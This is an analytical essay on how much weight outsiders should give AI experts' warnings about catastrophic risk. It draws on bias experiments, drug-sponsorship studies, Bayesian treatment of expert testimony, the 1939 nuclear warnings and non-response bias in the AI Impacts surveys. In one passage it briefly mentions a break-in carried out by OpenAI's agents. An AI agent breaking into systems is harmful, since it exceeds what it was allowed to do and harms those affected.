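Warnings about the bias don't seem to work either. In earlier research, Babcock and colleagues told people about it before they bargained. The people who were warned expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. An expert who discloses an interest in AI may therefore still be biased by it. Listing the weaknesses in one's own case is more promising, but Stark and Milyavsky report that a study of practising lawyers with real cases found no benefit. The lawyers may have cared more about winning than the students did.

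Some evidence also comes from real negotiations. Loewenstein and Babcock asked school board presidents and teachers' union leaders in Pennsylvania to list nearby towns comparable to their own, since pay in similar towns helps settle what teachers should earn. According to Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*, the boards consistently listed towns with low salaries and the unions listed towns with high ones. Autor cautions that they may have answered strategically, and they weren't assigned their jobs at random. But the finding suggests how motivated reasoning about AI could work. There is no agreed list of technologies comparable to AI, so a safety researcher may think of nuclear weapons and a chip salesman of past panics about automation, and each may find the comparison obvious.

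### Exaggerating and believing

People who exaggerate on purpose should stop when they answer in private and earn money for being right. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested this with 112 people in groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each of them. All four read the same information about an invented company. The advisers gave public advice on its price, then wrote down a valuation that only the experimenter would see. They earned a $3 bonus if this valuation was within $3 million of $14 million, the figure chosen by a panel of finance and accounting professors.

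The sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The gap was about as wide in their public advice on the most a buyer should pay, so they evidently believed that advice. They also badly underestimated their own bias. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'.

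Some advisers in this experiment earned a flat fee, some earned more if their client got a good price, and others hoped for future business from the client. Being on a client's side was enough to bias their private valuations, and how they were paid made no clear difference. For AI, this suggests that a professor who has worked closely with a company for years could be biased without owning shares in it, and that an employee who sells their shares may remain biased. But the sums in the experiment were around $9, and shares worth millions could have a larger effect.

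Moore and colleagues also tested 139 professional auditors on five hypothetical cases. Those who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The difference is modest, but the auditors may have been unusually careful because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after it was convicted of obstructing justice.

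These experiments matter for AI mainly because they show that people can be sincere and still be biased. Coxon, for example, probably meant his warning but could still have reached it by motivated reasoning. We can't use the experiments to estimate the size of the effect among AI experts, because nobody knows how to convert a gap in dollars between students who have just learned about a case into a gap in the probability of extinction between people who have thought about it for years.

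A seller's adviser obviously wants a high price, and someone who works at an AI company just as obviously wants AI to be important. It is much less obvious that they want AI to be dangerous, so we should be more confident that AI experts are biased about how important AI is than about how dangerous it is.

### What drug companies' money does to research

Medicine has better evidence on what happens when large amounts of real money are at stake. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked, so if half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The reviewers rated the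 quality of the evidence as moderate for the first finding and low for the second.

This difference could arise partly because companies mostly pay for trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work. But the conclusions of sponsored studies were also less likely to agree with the studies' own results, and a company's knowledge of its drug doesn't explain that well.

The usual measures of sloppy methods did not explain the bias. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who is getting which treatment. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other points at which a sponsor can influence a study, such as framing the question, analysing the data and choosing which results to publish.

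Most of these depend on controlling a study. An AI company controls the study when it tests its own models, so the drug findings are a good reason to be wary of such tests. They are less relevant to Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone, because that was an opinion and his employer had no trial to design.

The drug findings also suggest that AI companies will understate the danger of AI rather than exaggerate it. A drug company wants to find that its product works and does little harm, and the equivalent for an AI company is that its models are capable and safe. This inference is partly a guess, because only four of the papers could be combined to compare results on harm, and they were too imprecise to show a difference either way.

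### Why most philosophers of religion believe in God

Philosophy offers a good example of selection into a field with very little money involved. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, 66.95% of respondents accepted or leaned towards atheism, according to *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?*. About 19% accepted or leaned towards theism, but among specialists in the philosophy of religion the figure was nearly 70%.

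A believer can say that philosophers of religion tend to believe in God because they have studied the arguments most closely and found them convincing. An atheist can reply that people who already believe in God are more likely to go into the field. A survey showing that these philosophers tend to believe in God would be consistent with both explanations.

When the philosopher Helen De Cruz surveyed philosophers of religion, 17 (12.2%) had gone from belief to nonbelief, and 13 (9.4%) had gone from atheism or agnosticism to belief. These changes left the group with four fewer believers than it would otherwise have had, so most of the theist majority must have been there from the start, which is strong evidence for selection.

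A believer could reply that most of the people in De Cruz's survey were theists, so there were more believers who could lose their faith. If 70% of the roughly 139 respondents had started out as believers, then about 18% of the believers lost their belief, while about 31% of the nonbelievers gained one. Perhaps the arguments for God are better than most philosophers think, or perhaps nonbelievers who spend years among believing colleagues tend to adopt their beliefs. People who lost their faith may also have moved to another subject, in which case a survey of specialists would miss them.

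AI safety researchers are in a similar position. Few people take up AI safety unless they already suspect that AI is dangerous, so we learn little from the fact that nearly all safety researchers think it is. We would learn more from how their estimates of the risk have changed since they started, and from what happened to the people who left the field.

### Who goes into AI and who leaves

Selection surely makes people in AI more likely than others to think AI is important, and it probably makes the staff of frontier AI companies more likely to think powerful AI is near. It could make them either more or less likely to think AI is dangerous.

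In the earlier example of 1,000 students, the 100 who were worried were the most likely to go into AI. Suppose instead that most of them refuse to help build something they fear, so that only one in twenty goes into AI, compared with one in ten of the others. The field then gains 5 worried people and 90 unworried ones. About 5% of the field is worried, compared with 10% of the students, so a survey of the field would make AI look safer than a survey of all the students would.

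Worried staff also leave, as Hinton, Kokotajlo and Coxon did. Each departure lowers the average level of worry among those who remain, even though none of them has changed their mind. They are also left with calmer colleagues, whose views they may absorb.

Which effect is stronger probably depends on the job. Safety teams attract worried people, and so do companies that advertise their caution, such as Anthropic. Ordinary machine learning research doesn't have that attraction, and people who think the whole field is dangerous have a good reason to avoid it. Selection could easily have left the field with many researchers who are less worried than they should be, although the barber argument usually assumes that AI researchers are too worried.

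### What hearing the arguments does

If insiders are worried because of what they know, outsiders should become more worried when they hear the same arguments. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about AI risk, gave a talk at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after.

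In the survey, people estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming companies carry on largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people in the audience, 89 answered both times. They chose from seven ranges, and the median answer rose from the range centred on 50% to the one centred on 70%. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people didn't change their answer, but 29 gave a higher one afterwards and only 6 gave a lower one.

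Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates, nobody lowered theirs, and the average rise was 12 percentage points. Estimates from the 32 who had heard a great deal rose by an average of 3 points. None of the 10 self-described experts became more worried, and two became less worried.

We would expect this if the arguments are good and the experts already knew them, but also if Soares is a persuasive speaker and newcomers didn't know the best replies. The survey can't show which explanation is right, because there was no comparison group that heard a talk from a sceptic. Everyone answered again straight after the event, and some may have felt they ought to sound worried, although the poll was anonymous.

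In the answers from before the talk, people who had already heard a lot of the arguments were no more worried than newcomers. If hearing the arguments made people permanently more worried, we would expect the first group to have been more worried. Perhaps the effect wears off, or perhaps newcomers only attend a talk with that title if they are already frightened.

The audience was unusual. In 2023, ESPAI asked AI researchers a similar question, and their mean answer was 16.2%. The Harvard audience was 34 points above that before Soares spoke, and his talk added only 6. Some of the difference must come from the wording and from more than two years of rapid progress in AI, but much of it probably comes from selection in who attended the talk. Kestin and Soares suggest that selection into AI careers may have made the researchers' estimates too low.

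Most people in that room presumably had no stake in whether AI is dangerous, yet about a third of them became more worried within roughly an hour. New employees at an AI company hear such arguments for months. If they become more worried, the cause may be the arguments rather than their shares.

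## How much an interested expert's word is worth

The barber argument says that outsiders should give experts' warnings "little weight", but doesn't say how little. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, makes the question more precise. It is simplest when written with odds:

odds after hearing the testimony = odds before × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the testimony if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) calls this ratio a natural measure of how informative evidence is. A ratio above 1 should make the listener more confident in the claim, a ratio below 1 should make them less confident,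 and a ratio of 1 should leave their confidence unchanged.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A listener thinks there is a 5% chance that AI is seriously dangerous and asks one expert, who will either warn or reassure. A neutral expert would warn with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio of a warning is 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4, so a warning raises the odds from 1:19 to 4:19, or a probability of about 17%. The table repeats this calculation for an expert who profits from alarm and one who profits from calm.

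| Expert | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it isn't | Likelihood ratio of a warning | Listener's belief after a warning | Listener's belief after reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 17% | 1.3% |
| Profits from alarm | 0.95 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 8% | 0.7% |
| Profits from calm | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8 | 30% | 3.2% |

If these experts each judged 2,000 technologies, 100 of them dangerous, the expert who profits from alarm would warn of 95 dangerous ones and 1,140 harmless ones, so most of the warnings would be false. The expert who profits from calm would miss 60 of the dangerous ones, but would give only 135 warnings, 40 of them correct.

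Reassurance counts for more when it comes from an expert who profits from alarm. If that expert says there is nothing to worry about, the listener's belief falls to 0.7%, compared with 1.3% if a neutral expert says the same.

The warning from the expert who profits from alarm still raises the listener's belief from 5% to 8%. To justify ignoring it completely, the listener would have to think the expert would be just as likely to warn if there were no danger. The size of the discount depends heavily on the false alarm rate, which is the probability that the expert would warn when there is no danger. If it were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the warning would raise the listener's belief to 14%, close to the 17% that a neutral expert's warning produces. Nobody has measured this rate for AI experts.

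The listener may also not know whether a particular expert's stake has affected what they say. If 70% of the experts who profit from alarm behave like neutral ones, as 70% of Spamann's law students may have done, a warning from a randomly chosen expert in that group brings the listener's estimate to about 12%.

It is often unclear whether AI founders profit from alarm or from calm. If the listener thinks the two are equally likely, a founder's warning has a ratio of about 2 and raises the listener's belief to about 10%. It is therefore worth less than a neutral expert's warning, even though the founder may be speaking against their own interest.

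### When a biased adviser is more useful

Political scientists have long known that biased advice can be useful. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) builds on a 1985 model by Randall Calvert and argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to dangers in a way that a neutral adviser cannot.

In the worked example, suppose a regulator also starts at 5% and will act only if the probability rises above 20%. A warning from the neutral expert would raise the regulator's estimate only to 17%, while a warning from the expert who profits from calm would raise it to 30%. That expert will warn only about 7% of the time, but neither of the other two experts could change the decision.

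When two experts with the same stake disagree, the listener should lean towards the one whose answer goes against that stake. If one neutral expert warns and another reassures, their opinions cancel out and the listener's belief stays at 5%. If both experts profit from calm and reached their opinions independently, the same split raises the listener's belief to 21%. If both profit from alarm, it lowers that belief to 1%.

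Something like this probably happens in medicine. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of papers funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may have picked better drugs to study. But if bias explains much of the gap, a doctor should take particular notice when a company's own study finds against its drug.

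### A thousand experts with the same bias

One warning from an expert who profits from alarm is weak evidence, but many such warnings can add up to strong evidence if the experts formed their opinions independently. For ten such experts, multiplying their likelihood ratios gives about 99, which would raise the listener's belief in the danger from 5% to 84%. A thousand of them would make the listener practically certain.

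Independence here means that if you already knew whether the danger was real, hearing one expert's opinion wouldn't help you guess another's. Experts who share a bias aren't independent. Suppose that a need for funding affects the whole field in the same way, so that either everyone warns or nobody does. Then a thousand warnings are exactly as likely as one, whether or not the danger is real, and the listener's estimate shouldn't go above 8%.

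Goldman proves a more general version of this using the example of a guru with devoted followers. Once we know what the guru believes, a follower's agreement is new evidence only if the follower is more likely to agree when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong. A follower who copies the guru only 80% of the time still adds no evidence if the copying doesn't depend on whether the guru is right.

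Even a small chance of shared bias limits how much agreement among experts can prove. Suppose the listener thinks there is a 10% chance that some common pressure would make every expert in the field warn of danger even if there were none. Unanimous warnings then have a probability of at least 0.1 if there is no danger and at most 1 if there is, so their likelihood ratio can't exceed 10. If the listener initially thinks danger is 5% likely, the warnings can't raise that above about 34%, however many experts there are.

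The same thing happens when experts give numerical estimates. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that a group of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on this number tend to be "remarkably low". For example, if the errors of a thousand equally accurate experts have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, the average of their estimates is only about as accurate as the average of five independent ones.

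The 1,171 people who signed the July 2026 statement on pacing AI count as far fewer than 1,171 independent witnesses, because many of them work together, have seen the same test results and own shares in the same companies. But a thousand AI researchers who see no danger may share a bias too, perhaps because they all like their work and want to continue it. Goldman thinks bias across a whole discipline is harder for an outsider to spot than one expert's financial interest. Researchers in a field that competes for money may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence, and the colleagues an outsider might consult for a second opinion have the same motive.

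Philosophers disagree about how much dependence between experts weakens their agreement as evidence. *When experts disagree* (2006) argues that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that his proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. One reason to doubt the principle is that some people are good at choosing whom to follow. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, argues that dependence alone doesn't make a group unreliable, since experts who talk to each other can correct each other's mistakes. He thinks it matters more whether they think for themselves and bring different skills and knowledge. Ten identical experts working alone would be like one expert checking the same evidence ten times. By that standard, agreement between a philosopher, a computer security specialist and a machine learning professor is worth more than agreement between three people from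 the same team.

### Testing the barber analogy

As Burleigh saw, a customer who ignores the barber can still look in a mirror, but outsiders who ignore AI experts lose information they can't easily replace. The mirror also makes it harder for the barber to exaggerate the need for a haircut, whereas AI experts can exaggerate with less risk of being found out. Outsiders therefore need AI experts more than a customer needs a barber, but they also have more reason to be careful about trusting them.

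An outsider deciding how far to discount an AI expert's warning should look at whether the expert would benefit from the response they recommend. An AI safety researcher who calls for more safety research would benefit, as would a founder who says a careful company, such as their own, should build powerful AI first. A founder who calls for a halt that would bind their own company is closer to arguing against their own interest.

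The saying that you shouldn't ask a barber whether you need a haircut assumes that a seller's advice makes people want to buy. But the head of an AI company who says that AI could cause human extinction is warning people about the company's own product, which is a strange thing for a seller to do. Such a warning could only indirectly make people want to buy, for instance by impressing investors with the product's power.

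So the founder who plays down the risk is still the closest match to the barber, though customers can try the product to see whether they need it.

Among people who warn about AI, the barber analogy fits AI safety researchers best. They sell a remedy, and the product they call deadly is usually someone else's. But outsiders can't check their claims the way a barber's customer can check a haircut in the mirror, so a dentist is a better comparison. A dentist earns money from fillings, and patients can't see most of their own teeth. Sensible people still listen to dentists, but they may ask for a second opinion from one who won't be doing the work, especially if the treatment is expensive.

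### Wiblin's dilemma

In his reply to Matthews, Wiblin imagined that the people most worried about AI were chefs, musicians and magazine copy editors. They would have nothing to gain from the worry, but they know so little about AI that nobody would find them more convincing than computer scientists. A critic who dismisses experts as biased and everyone else as ignorant can't learn from anyone.

This is a good objection to dismissing experts completely, but a critic can answer it by giving their views less weight instead. Bias and ignorance both move the likelihood ratio closer to 1, but rarely all the way. A chef's warning might have a ratio of 1.1 and an interested expert's 1.6. The critic can consistently think that both warnings are weak evidence and that the expert's is stronger.

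The critic can also look for informed people who are not biased in the usual direction, such as retired researchers, experts in neighbouring fields, and insiders whose warnings cost them money. An expert's interests are only one of five kinds of evidence that Goldman says a novice can use to choose between experts. The others are the arguments each side gives, how many other experts agree, what qualified people think of each expert's competence, and how the expert's past predictions turned out.

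A novice can learn something from a debate between experts even when the arguments are too technical to follow. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns against judging by how quick and smooth the answers are, because people can train themselves to answer that way. The novice also does better to watch the debate than to rely on a participant's account of it. *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, claims that some eminent scientists dismiss concerns about AI "without articulating much in the way of counterargument". If true, that would count against those scientists, but it is a participant's account, since Yudkowsky and Soares argue for the other side.

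I think this answer works, but a critic who says they would listen to an expert who gave up money to speak should become at least somewhat more worried when one does. If the critic then finds a new reason to dismiss that expert, Wiblin's objection applies again. In practice, people who learn a lot about AI usually acquire a stake in it, so the critic may have to settle for comparing experts whose stakes would bias them in different directions.

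### Discounting testimony and rejecting arguments

An expert who says "I have seen our unreleased models, and they frighten me" is asking to be trusted, so their honesty and their stake both matter. But when an expert argues from a public fact, a listener who can check the fact and follow the reasoning doesn't need to know who is speaking. The essay title *Argument Screens Off Authority* summarizes this point.

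Coxon was making an argument when he cited the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Ball criticized the example for requiring no inside knowledge, and was right that Coxon's testimony added little. But Coxon's stake is also no reason to reject the example, since anyone can consider, without inside knowledge, how much we can learn about extinction from the break-in.

Most real arguments about AI combine reasoning that a listener may be able to follow with premises the listener has to take on trust. It is reasonable to discount those premises if the speaker has a stake in them. Hahn and colleagues make a similar point about climate change, where it matters whether an argument comes from a scientist, a politician or a manufacturer of high-emission products. Their experiments suggest that people combine the strength of an argument with the reliability of its source roughly as Bayes' rule recommends,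 so a good argument convinces them more when its source is more reliable.

A stake can also affect which arguments a person offers. Someone who benefits from alarm about AI may give three sound reasons to worry and leave out four sound reasons not to. The listener should still take the three reasons seriously, but should also look for what is missing, preferably by asking someone with the opposite stake.

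### The physicists who warned about the bomb

Wiblin's comparison with nuclear weapons is a useful test, because the physicists who gave the warning had a stake in it. In *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, Einstein (1939) suggested that private donors fund their experiments and industrial laboratories provide the equipment. A Library of Congress (2020) blog post calls this a "somewhat backhand" request. Szilard, who drafted the letter, had no university position that summer. He had borrowed $2,000 to rent the radium for his first fission experiment, and the US Navy had recently turned down his request for money.

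By the barber's rule, Roosevelt should have given the letter little weight, because the physicists were describing a danger he couldn't check and the remedy was to fund their research. Szilard seems to have recognized this conflict of interest. When he joined Columbia University's payroll in November 1940, under a $40,000 government contract, he took a low salary of $4,000 a year, partly because he had helped persuade the government to spend the money.

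Physicists as a group later gained far more than that. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) write in *Nuclear Fission* that the profession moved from "genteel poverty" to permanent dependence on government funding. They also support Wiblin's guess about who would notice the danger first, writing that scientists have no special foresight and that their only head start is being close to the tools that may shape the future.

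Physicists with much the same stake disagreed about the danger. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, said that anyone who thought atomic energy could be used with the means then available was "talking moonshine". In early 1939, according to Szilard, Enrico Fermi thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Similarly, the listener in the worked example, who is left with a probability of 8% after discounting the warning, could still have plenty of reason to act.

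Experts can also overstate a danger that is real. Frisch and Peierls (1940), two physicists in Britain, wrote in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* that about a pound of separated uranium would be enough for a bomb, and urged the government to start production as soon as possible. The true figure was tens of kilograms, so they had made the bomb look much easier to build than it was. There is no sign that self-interest caused the mistake. They said that the number depended on unconfirmed theory and that separating a small amount of uranium would settle it. An official who rejected the whole memorandum because of the exaggeration would have made a far worse mistake.

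The *Franck Report*, written in June 1945 by some of the scientists working on the bomb, argued against using it on Japan without warning and proposed international controls. These included rationing uranium, even though that could have prevented the development of civilian nuclear power. The report also predicted that other countries might need only three or four years to overcome the American lead, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later. A government applying the worked example would have given this report more weight than the 1939 letter, because the report's authors were no longer asking for more of their own work.

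The nuclear case shows that experts with a stake can be right about an enormous danger. It doesn't show how often they are, since people remember Szilard because the bomb worked. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarizes a study of Szilard by Katja Grace, credits him with several successful predictions, but MIRI is Soares's institute and commissioned the study partly for its lessons about AI. Szilard's claim was also much easier to test than the claim that AI will cause human extinction. Once he had the radium, he and a colleague needed one afternoon to show that splitting uranium releases the neutrons a chain reaction requires. Nobody has found an experiment that could settle the question about AI so quickly.

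## Who is asked and who answers in surveys of AI researchers

There is no quick experiment like Szilard's to show how dangerous AI is, so people often count expert opinions instead. A survey can include researchers who would never have chosen to issue a public warning, as Amodei and Coxon did. But it includes only those who reply. When AI Impacts ran the best-known survey of AI researchers in 2023, about 85% of the people it contacted didn't reply.

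### How ESPAI works

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, ran ESPAI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The questions have hardly changed, so a description of the 2023 round mostly applies to the others.

For the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues listed people who had published peer-reviewed research in the previous year at any of six venues (five conferences and a journal). They found contact details for around 20,000 people and wrote to each of them. The 2022 round had used only two of the conferences, NeurIPS and ICML.

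The list determines who can take part. A doctoral student with a paper at NeurIPS gets an invitation, but the head of an AI company usually doesn't, and neither does an engineer whose employer keeps the work secret. The list may also miss many researchers who study AI's present harms, because they publish at other conferences. ESPAI therefore provides little evidence about the views of executives with products to sell. It is more useful for finding out whether the rest of the field shares those executives' worries.

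According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace published on 31 October 2025 to answer critics, the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". It didn't mention risk, so people who worry about AI had no special reason to open it. Respondents received $50 each. The team also announces the survey in advance and sends many reminders. In 2022, 8% or 9% of people replied to test versions of the invitation, compared with about 17% after several reminders.

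To keep the survey short, the software picks questions at random for each person, and most questions reach between 5% and 50% of respondents. The people who get a particular question should therefore differ from the rest only by chance. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, and 95% of those who answered anything reached the last page. Some critics saw that only part of the sample answered a question about extinction and wrongly concluded that everyone else had skipped it.

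Every respondent gets two questions about catastrophe. One asks them to suppose that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey calls high-level machine intelligence, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst outcome is "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. The other question, near the end of the survey, asks directly about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. It has three versions, and each respondent sees only one.

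| What the question asks about | Median answer in 2023 |
|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction | 5% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 5% |

The question about losing control covers fewer possibilities than the one above it, since AI could also cause extinction while under somebody's control, for instance as a weapon. Its probability should therefore be no higher, but its median was twice as high. No respondent contradicted themselves, because nobody saw both versions. The mention of losing control may have made respondents think of a particular scenario. Because the wording affected the answers this much, the 5% is a rough figure even before we consider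 who gave it.

### What the respondents said

In the 2023 survey, 2,778 researchers took part, about 15% of those invited. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Kestin and Soares report a median of 5% on the plainest extinction question, which 1,321 people answered. The mean was much higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very large numbers.

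Nevertheless, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. So roughly a third of all respondents expected AI to turn out well and also saw a serious chance of disaster. We would expect optimism from people whose careers depend on AI, but it's harder to see how their careers would make them fear a disaster.

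More than half of the respondents also thought that misinformation, authoritarian control and worsening inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern, and they broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks should have a higher priority. That last answer looks the most self-interested, since researchers were recommending research. But few of them worked on safety, and moving money to safety could leave less for the work of most of the others.

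*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the 352 respondents to the 2016 survey gave a median probability of 5% to an extremely bad outcome, the same as in 2023. The money to be made in AI grew enormously between those years. If money made researchers express more alarm, the median would probably have risen. The unchanged median is weak evidence against such an effect, because different people answered each time, and because so many people choose round numbers that the median can stay at 5% even when opinion shifts substantially.

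AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024 but had not published the results by the end of October 2025. It sums up the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought" in the subtitle of *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Alexander's figure of more than half of respondents giving at least 10% probably comes from the 2024 survey, since in 2023 more than half did so on only one of the four questions.

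The 2024 survey had over 40% fewer respondents than the 2023 survey. AI Impacts says that tens of thousands of people did not take part in 2024. If that means at least 20,000, the response rate was no higher than about 7%, roughly half the 2023 rate. The 2024 figures are more current but probably more prone to non-response bias.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Many researchers would lose something from a slowdown, so their stake doesn't easily explain that answer. But people who badly want AI to slow down also have a good reason to respond if the invitation reveals the survey's subject.

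It isn't entirely clear what ESPAI's respondents are picturing when they estimate the probability of catastrophe. Some wrote in risks other than extinction, and Grace's impression is that AI researchers worry about those more often than about extinction. A headline such as "Researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction" may therefore overstate what they meant.

Some critics suspect that people say 5% when they mean something tiny. In a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, one group saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts correctly replies that someone who means 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. But the experiment may also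 mean that many people have no settled number in mind, which is a problem unrelated to rounding.

### The arithmetic of non-response

Non-response bias depends on how many people stay silent and on how different they are. Suppose a share *r* of the people invited reply. Call the respondents' mean answer *R*, the mean that the non-respondents would have given *N*, and the true mean among everyone invited *T*. The true mean is the weighted average of the two groups:

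T = r × R + (1 − r) × N

Subtracting this from R gives the bias:

R − T = (1 − r) × (R − N)

In the earlier example of 140 people in AI, 62.5% of those who answered the questionnaire were worried, compared with about 22% of those who didn't, a gap of 41 percentage points. Because 66% of people didn't reply, the survey overstated worry in the whole group by 27 percentage points.

ESPAI had a response rate of 15%, so its mean is off by 85% of any gap between respondents and non-respondents. If non-respondents would have given a mean of 8% instead of the respondents' 16.2%, the true mean would be about 9%. With 2,778 respondents, chance alone will rarely shift a percentage by more than about two points, but the large sample doesn't reduce the error from non-response. For a given gap, that error depends only on the share of people who replied.

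We can't calculate the bias from the formula, because nobody knows what the researchers who didn't reply think, but we can use it to set limits. Suppose AI Impacts invites 20,000 people, 3,000 reply, and half of those hold some view. If none of the other 17,000 hold it, the share among everyone invited is 1,500 out of 20,000, or 7.5%. If all of them hold it, the share is 92.5%. A survey with a 15% response rate can't narrow that range without some assumption about the nonrespondents.

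The limits are still of some use. If every researcher who didn't respond had answered 0% to the extinction question, the mean among everyone invited would still be 2.4%, which is high for a risk of human extinction. About a thousand published AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. AI Impacts says that people used to claim nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. The survey refutes that claim, whatever the non-respondents think.

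A more realistic range depends on how much more likely worried researchers were to reply. If people who hold a view are *k* times as likely to answer as people who don't, the odds of finding the view among respondents are *k* times the odds among everyone invited. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with *k* as the likelihood ratio. The table applies this formula to the lowest and highest shares of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe in 2023.

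| How many times as likely worried researchers were to reply | True share, if 38% of respondents were worried | True share, if 51% of respondents were worried |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 38% | 51% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 41% |
| 2 | 23% | 34% |
| 3 | 17% | 26% |
| 5 | 11% | 17% |

If fewer than one in ten AI researchers are this worried, the worried ones must have been more than five times as likely to reply as the others. That would be a large difference for an invitation that didn't mention risk. But a ratio of 1.5 or 2 is plausible, and it would mean that a sizeable minority of the field is worried, not half.

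A difference in who replies could more easily change the well-known median of 5%. AI Impacts argues that people who dropped out could not have changed it, because the 45th percentile of answers to the extinction questions was also 5%. So at least 55% of respondents gave 5% or more. If the share was close to 55%, the true median would be below 5% once researchers who would give such answers were a little over 1.2 times as likely to reply as the rest. It might then be 2% or 3%, which would hardly change what governments ought to do, but "the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5%" would be false.

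### Comparing those who answered with those who didn't

In a January 2024 comment on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader called lilly argued that many AI researchers may not have opened the survey because they aren't very concerned about the risks, and that they would have answered differently from those who responded. Lilly estimated that the team had spent about $138,000 on payments, which could have bought a much higher response rate from a smaller random sample.

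AI Impacts thinks its response rate is respectable for a survey of this kind. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys by Hamilton, in which the median rate was 26% and the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10%. A University College London survey of AI researchers had a rate of 4%. These comparisons show that Grace's team did its job well, but not that the answers are representative, since all of these surveys could be biased in the same way.

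The team made more informative checks in 2023, when it looked up details of many non-respondents and compared them with respondents. Most groups responded at similar rates, but women responded at about 66% of the overall rate, and those who answered generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Women were only about a tenth of the people invited, so even if the share of worried people were 20 percentage points lower among women than among men, their low response would have raised the overall share by less than one point.

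People who had been undergraduates in Asia also responded less, at 84% of the overall rate, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction. Correcting for their lower response rate would make the field look slightly more worried. The largest differences mentioned in the discussion of the AI Impacts post were about 1.5-fold, between academia and industry and between junior and senior researchers. Academics and people in industry both had medians of at least 5%, so the mix of the two groups can't have produced that number.

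These checks can miss bias that arises when people's opinions affect whether they reply, because the team could look up a non-respondent's gender, country or employer, but not their opinion. More data of the same kind wouldn't fix this. Suppose that a field has 1,000 academics and 1,000 people in industry, and that 300 in each group are worried. If 30% of the worried and 10% of the others reply, each group sends back 160 answers. Both response rates are 16%, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the bias, but 56% of the respondents are worried, compared with 30% of the field.

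AI Impacts has a better argument, based on how much thought respondents said they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% called it a particular interest, which limits how many AI safety researchers can have been in the sample, since nearly all of them would have chosen that answer. Among respondents who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", meaning that it had come up in conversation a few times at most, the median probability given for extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%.

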